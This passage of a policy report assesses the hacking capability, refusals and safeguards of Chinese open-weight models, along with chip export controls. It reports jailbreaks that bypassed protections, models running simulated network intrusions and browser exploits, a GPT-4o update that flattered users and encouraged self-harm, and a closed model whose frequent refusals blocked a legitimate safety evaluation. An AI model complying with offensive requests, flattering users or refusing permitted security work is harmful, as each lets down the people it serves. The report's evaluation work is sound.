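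This probably explains why another evaluator's results look worse. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only compliance and detail, not accuracy, so the results don't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone trying to make a weapon.

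Z.ai added stronger protections to its next model, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed these protections in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their finding nonetheless fits the earlier results, as well as a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards.

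In its refusal tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights but tested the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters switched on. This is a fair comparison of what a would-be attacker can obtain. It is weaker evidence about whether Z.ai trains its models to refuse less often than Anthropic or OpenAI does, because the American results reflect filters as well as training.

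### How much help they could give

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. One test, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model earns credit for every stage it completes. The final stage, and the most serious outcome, is running code of the model's choice on the target. K3 earned 32% of the available credit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 didn't reach the final stage on any of the flaws, while the best models reached it on an average of 20.

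In the other test, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines, to which it already has access. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average, K3 to step 17 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the two most capable closed models did so six and seven times. The institutes conclude that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to.

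GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced three weeks later, was a larger step. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, reports scores more than double GLM-5.2's on exploitation tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that performance had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model.

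Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could compromise six recent releases of Firefox, a browser with 200 million users, for about $1,000 in computing. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in its published code but had not yet delivered the fixes to users. In the tests, loading a web page was enough to expose a user's files and saved passwords.

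### What publishing the weights removes

The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, look for patterns of misuse and ban accounts. It can also withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

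Once the weights are public, anyone who runs the model can switch off the accompanying filters, and the developer cannot see what they use it for. Releasing a corrected version does not fix the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the refusals trained into a model, so CAISI treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how little of a developer's protection remains once a model's weights are public. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested it during the delay. Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen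 report that Z.ai added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai can enforce the screening and monitoring only on its own service.

The evidence of danger from text models comes mostly from tests, while harm from image models is better documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

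### The preparation window

If open-weight models reliably reach a given level of hacking skill some months after closed ones, defenders can use the closed model during those months to find flaws and fix them before attackers have an equivalent that nobody can monitor. Britain's AISI makes this argument in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which also measures how long that delay is.

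AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need ten years of security experience, and allowed five attempts at each. It also ran the 32-step network attack. It then looked for the closed model with results similar to those of each open-weight model.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed equivalent | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI, internal tests | Not given | 6 to 10 months |
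| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined hacking score | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, hacking index | Closed frontier of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI concludes that the window has narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. The newer range mainly describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models AISI tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months on the network attack, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not the best closed model of its time.

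The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Barry's tests and those of AISI and CAISI don't agree well enough to show whether the window widened again after GLM-5.2. Barry puts GLM-5.3 at about the frontier level of January or February 2026, six to seven months before August. AISI and CAISI had already put GLM-5.2 at about that level, even though GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking. The evidence supports only a rough window of four to seven months.

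Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview tested the idea in practice. The defenders it chose as early users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues write that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. If they are right, the defenders' head start lasted less than five months, from 7 April to the end of August. GLM-5.3 scores below Mythos Preview on Barry's index, so defenders may have had longer before an open-weight model fully matched it. But the Firefox result suggests that an open-weight model can be dangerous without matching Mythos Preview.

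Finding a flaw also protects users only once the fix reaches them, and a published fix can help attackers, as it did in the Firefox tests. A few months is enough time for a browser maker to repair its product, but it is short for a hospital or small company that rarely updates its systems. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes their call as an admission that nobody can now keep these capabilities from malicious users.

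The window matters more because attacks with open-weight models cost less. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro is weaker at such attacks, but about seventy attempts with it cost as much as one with Claude.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

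Moonshot tried a different protection with K3.1 Pro. Before the open release, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, reasoning that users cannot unlock a skill the model never learned. It also trained a version with that material left in. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 scored 33.3%, the version trained with that material scored 90.5%, and the released model scored 81%.

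The cuts removed 9.5 points of a 57.2-point gain, or about a sixth. Percentages understate differences near the top of a scale, so odds are a better guide. K3's odds of solving a task were 0.5 to 1, compared with 9.5 to 1 for the uncut version and 4.3 to 1 for the released model. Measured by the logarithm of the odds, as on CAISI's scale, the cuts removed about 27% of the gain. All these figures come from Moonshot, but it would probably have reported a larger effect if it had wanted to exaggerate its precautions.

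This is partly because Moonshot made the cuts in post-training, too late to affect what K3 had already learned. Casper and colleagues describe how hard it is to remove knowledge once a model has learned it. The most successful filtering experiments have removed whole fields, such as the biology relevant to weapons, from pretraining data, though one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective.

Hacking is probably a harder case for filtering than biology, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Z.ai writes that GLM-5.3's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for filtering. Moonshot's experiment suggests that late filtering slows the growth of hacking skill but doesn't prevent it. It doesn't show whether earlier and broader filtering would work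 better, or how much coding ability the model would lose as a result.

One company's restraint also does little to limit what attackers can get. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, higher than the filtered K3.1 Pro.

### The case for releasing them anyway

Supporters of open release point out that defenders use the same weights. Organisations that host a model themselves can keep sensitive code in-house, and no supplier can change or retire the model. AISI, despite its warnings, relies on open weights for some of its safety research. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software need strong tools too, and that a few closed developers should not decide who gets them. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive,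 Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

Claude Opus 4.7's strict refusals stopped SaferAI from completing a safety evaluation, and a company testing its own network could run into the same problem. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI still thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

The simulated attacks also leave out much of what makes real ones difficult. AISI's network has no defenders watching it, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure a route to the end exists. K3's single success in ten attempts is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against well-guarded companies. This objection applies less to the Firefox tests, which used real software.

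The most important argument is about what a release should be compared with. By early 2025, experts broadly agreed that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives. Even without models like Mythos, researchers can already find many of the flaws that such models find, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Closed models can also be misused. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work on almost any request, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an attacker can jailbreak a stronger closed model, publishing a weaker one adds little risk.

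The strength of that argument depends on how well closed developers guard their models. The best American models scored 20 out of 41 and reached step 28.5 with their developers' filters switched off. Ordinary customers can't use those versions, whereas anyone can get K3 at full strength. An open-weight model that is months behind can still add to what attackers can do if the closed models' protections hold, as Claude's did in Anthropic's tests. If those protections fail, the developer can at least repair them and ban the accounts it catches.

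The choice of baseline also matters because nobody can withdraw an open-weight release, and each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. Almost any new release adds only a little compared with the open-weight model before it, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro looks nearly harmless next to the DeepSeek model that outscored it. Between June and November 2026, a series of such steps took open-weight models from GLM-5.2 to K3.1 Pro.

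## Chip controls and proposals to restrict open weights

Since October 2022 the US government has tried to make new Chinese models harder to build, mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips. American law cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded or stop a company in Beijing from publishing more. R1's release in January 2025 began a long argument about whether the chip restrictions work.

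### How the controls work and where they leak

The United States requires a licence for sales of its most powerful AI chips to China. With fewer chips, a Chinese developer can train less, try out fewer ideas and serve fewer users. A shortage probably affects the final training run last. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. The reported training run for DeepSeek's V3 model, 2.788 million chip-hours, would have taken that many chips about 56 hours. Some of the chips were poorly suited to training, so the real figure is higher, but the run still needed only a small share of the company's computing. Most of the rest goes on experiments and on answering users.

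The reported fleet also illustrates three ways around the controls. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek probably bought its H800s before then. The H20, which is less efficient for training, was still legal in January 2025. The H100 had been banned from sale to China since its release, so any that DeepSeek owned must have been smuggled, although Nvidia called DeepSeek's work "fully export control compliant". A fourth way is to rent chips in another country. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described Moonshot looking for Nvidia chips in European data centres in early November 2026, when American law still allowed cloud companies to sell computing to Chinese customers.

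Chip smuggling into China has grown into a large business. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have reached the country. Amodei had argued that traders can hide $1 billion of smuggling but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He puts the price of DeepSeek's 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, and at that rate even 200,000 chips would cost about $4 billion.

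Stan also describes financing documents, obtained by Bloomberg, for a deal inside China. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers' owner, whose website presents it as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

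If the price is genuine, the controls are having some effect. Bloomberg estimates that the rent is about four and a half times the American rate, so the same budget buys less than a quarter of the computing. The deal is also small, covering 256 B300 chips at the usual eight per server. That is an eighth as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, though each B300 is much faster than the H800s DeepSeek used.

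### The dispute that R1 began

One side argues that R1 showed the chip controls were failing, or even helping China. When the controls began, some experts put the United States three years or more ahead, as Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, and by R1's release the lead was down to months. On this view, chip scarcity led Chinese engineers to use their hardware more efficiently, as DeepSeek did when it scheduled V3's training around the H800's slow links. Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports a version of this argument from Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, who thinks scarcity forces Chinese teams to optimise their algorithms and infrastructure in ways they otherwise wouldn't.

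Amodei replied that V3's savings were in line with the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was already falling about fourfold a year, so matching an American model from a year earlier should have cost a quarter to a third as much. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, which he counted as a further factor of two. Training it for one-eighth of the cost would therefore have been normal. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with his statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

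Amodei instead explained R1 by arguing that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it rather than $100,000 brought huge gains, and several companies could reach a similar level cheaply. He expected this to end quickly once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. He also denied that efficiency makes chips matter less, because companies that learn to train more cheaply put the savings into better models, and American companies could adopt DeepSeek's methods and run them on more chips. He thought the controls had to stop China from obtaining the millions of chips needed to build AI smarter than almost all humans, which he expected to arrive in 2026 or 2027.

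Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, but the point about shared methods holds, because an efficiency gain that everyone can copy leaves the ratio between two developers' effective computing power unchanged.

His figures also imply a lag, which is easier to check. If the computing needed to build a given model falls fourfold a year, a developer with 1/*R* of the leader's computing can match the leader's current model after log₄ *R* years. A tenfold disadvantage means a lag of 20 months, and a hundredfold one means 40. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Chinese executives estimate American infrastructure to be 10 to 100 times larger than China's. Yet most estimates for 2026 put the lag between two and eight months, which would correspond to a disadvantage of only 1.3 to 2.5 times.

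Chips still matter. A Chinese developer can concentrate its chips on one flagship model, and followers save computing by reusing proven ideas and, in some cases, American models' outputs. But the mismatch rules out the simplest argument for the controls, which is that a large chip shortage causes an equally large delay.

### Evidence since R1

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. At a summit that Z.ai and Tsinghua University held in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Lin gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). He said OpenAI has chips to spare for exploring new designs, while Chinese teams need nearly all of theirs for current projects. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, warned that the gap might be widening even though recent open releases suggested otherwise.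 *China's AI leaders warn of compute crunch* (Trivium China, 2026) reported on a March panel with the heads of Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi's model team. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win government help, but Z.ai also had good reason to sound confident, because it had just sold shares to the public.

Amodei predicted that it would soon stop being possible to catch up cheaply, but this has not come true so far. K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights, 21 months after R1. Lambert, who supports open models, wrote in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that it was surprising that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given the difference in computing power.

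Illegal chips may be part of the explanation. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports. The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB300, to Chinese companies. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Kratsios, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

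Of the two acts Kratsios alleges, buying the servers without a licence would break the export rules, but renting chips in Thailand may have been legal at the time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls the Commerce Department's later claims about the legal status of such arrangements contestable.

Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes K3 as an apparent triumph over American restrictions. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot evaded those restrictions, and K3 is poor evidence of what the company could do without Nvidia's best chips. Kratsios published no proof, however, so K3 doesn't settle the dispute.

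### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) cut off much of Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Its rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre cannot import chips for other customers and then rent them to Moonshot.

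"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H800 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H800s, little more than a third of the number in V3's training cluster. Linked data centres count as one. A Chinese developer could still rent smaller amounts at separate sites, which would help it serve users and run small experiments but would be impractical for a large training run.

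Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying American-owned customers are exempt.

Moonshot responded within days by dropping a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips.

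Longer gaps between releases would increase the lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. If every major Moonshot model arrived two months behind, as K3.1 Pro did, and releases were six months apart, the lag would average five months and reach eight just before each new release. If releases were twelve months apart, it would average eight months and reach 14. Other Chinese developers could release models in the meantime, but not if they lose their rented chips too. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, suggests that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

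If Amodei is right, the lag should grow during 2027, as American clusters expand and China's access to rented chips shrinks. Those who think scarcity makes labs more efficient would expect it to stay at a few months. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), from the July AI conference in Shanghai, is closer to the second view. It calls the limits on computing real but describes Chinese companies as adapting to them. K3 and K3.1 Pro came out before the rule, so the first useful test will be K3's successor. If that model has not appeared by the second half of 2027, Moonshot's reported fears were justified.

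Even then, the cause may be hard to identify. Lambert expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble as early as late 2026, and expects this to affect their models three to nine months later. That slowdown would come at about the same time as one caused by the rule. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out that the gap could also widen because American companies are using AI to speed up their own research.

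### Proposals aimed at the models

Proposals to restrict or respond to Chinese models address the worry that Americans will come to depend on them and the worry that anyone in the world can misuse them. Most would reduce dependence much more than misuse.

| Proposal | What it could reach | What it could not reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on use or hosting | Cloud and software companies in the US | Downloaded copies abroad, and criminals anywhere |
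| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Other users |
| Blacklisting or sanctions | The developer's purchases and dealings with Americans | Weights already available under a permissive licence |
| Mandatory testing | Companies that host or sell the models in the US | Publication in China |
| Action against distillation | Future copying from American services | Models already trained, and other teacher models |
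| Funding American open models | Users who want an alternative | Misuse of open weights |

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* supports efforts to "degrade" China's AI developers but expects a rushed ban to fail, because nobody can recall the weights and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. It still argues for doing something, because running a Chinese model on American hardware doesn't remove every risk. The model still repeats Communist Party positions, and the security firm CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write severely insecure code when prompts touched on politically sensitive subjects. Restricting only military and other critical uses would not be enough, since code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor.

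Lambert argues that bans on open models are impossible to implement because training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with serving one to the world. If the United States banned open models above a certain size, he argues, another country would train and publish them, and they would enter the American market with less oversight. He also expects governments to want open models more as AI becomes more powerful, because they will not accept control by one or a few companies. Mozilla similarly argues for ownership, citing examples such as a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Z.ai makes a related argument for sharing security tools widely.

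A ban would also be disruptive. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, were Chinese and open-weight. Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban that summer but decided against it. The November chip rule formally removed a Biden-era export classification for AI model weights. That classification was part of a wider regime that the Trump administration had said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

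A narrower ban would not need a new law. The Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign information technology to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to services in China. It used these powers in 2024 against one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, and in January 2025 against a whole category of technology, Chinese and Russian components for connected cars. Just Security proposes that the department test the models first and use the results to decide which developers and uses to restrict.

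Congress has gone further with rules for government buyers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two bills. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying covered Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to prohibit models from ten named Chinese developers and models that other companies substantially derive from them, including by distillation. That wording might cover some American products. An official would have to decide, for example, whether Thinking Machines' use of Kimi data makes Inkling "substantially" derived from Kimi. Neither bill had become law by mid-October. In early December Congress was still working on the defence bill and considering stricter chip controls for it, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's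 Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to named foreign companies. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025, under its Chinese name Zhipu. It has still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 since then, though the listing may have made them more expensive to build. By mid-October the department had not listed any company over distillation.

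Financial sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July, could do more against Moonshot because they would probably stop large American hosting companies from signing the agreement K3's licence requires. They would have less effect on GLM-5.3, whose MIT licence requires no such agreement.

**Testing.** The United States cannot make a Chinese developer submit a model before publishing it, but it can test the model quickly once the developer offers it as a service, as CAISI and its British counterpart did with K3 before the weights came out. Just Security reports that CAISI tested R1 within a week of release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. It calls for regular joint tests with allies and puts the cost of a robust CAISI at $60 million a year. CAISI's parent, NIST, can only issue voluntary standards, but other agencies could write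 them into contracts, as has happened with NIST's guidance for defence contractors. That would make testing compulsory for government suppliers but would not require anything of Moonshot.

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios issued a memorandum on "adversarial distillation", asking companies and government to share more information about it. Fudan University scholars described the memorandum as an escalation of American technology controls. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build K3. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that the outputs went into K3. The public had had access to Fable 5 for only 37 days when K3 appeared, which was too short to shape K3's pre-training but perhaps long enough for some fine-tuning. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's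 Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) calls for sanctions on "industrial-scale fraud" but not on distillation itself, since any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He expects the sanctions to slow Chinese progress without stopping it. Lambert doubts that tighter rules would decide the balance between open and closed models.

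Companies have so far done more than the government. In October Anthropic limited access to Claude's reasoning, began charging for some malicious requests and banned tens of thousands of accounts. According to Zhou, Anthropic says these measures cut the reasoning text that outsiders can extract by 90% to 99%. Anthropic warned that copying will move to less protected services unless other American providers do the same.

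**American alternatives.** Most of the money for competing open models has come from companies. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the start-up Reflection AI, which published its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. Nvidia benefits because capable open models give people another reason to buy its chips. Lambert expects American open models to start regaining users in early 2027. A shift to American models would reduce dependence on China and the spread of Communist Party narratives, but a capable American open-weight model would be just as available to attackers as a Chinese one.

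### Beijing's position on openness

Only China's government could stop these companies from publishing their models, but it has encouraged openness. Xi Jinping called for openness in AI development in July 2026, and Asia Society treats his remarks as an "open AI strategy" that affects competition with the United States. Beijing has little reason to stop a practice that puts Chinese models into products around the world while American companies charge for theirs.

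Chinese developers are encouraged, but not obliged, to release their weights. Alibaba already keeps some of its larger models closed, and Moonshot has tightened its licences. Lambert writes that economics alone determines the supply of open models, and that it is still unclear which business strategies can support publishing them. Free weights bring a Chinese company users and attention, but they also let competitors sell its model. A developer that needs more revenue to pay inflated chip prices may decide it can no longer afford to give away its best model.
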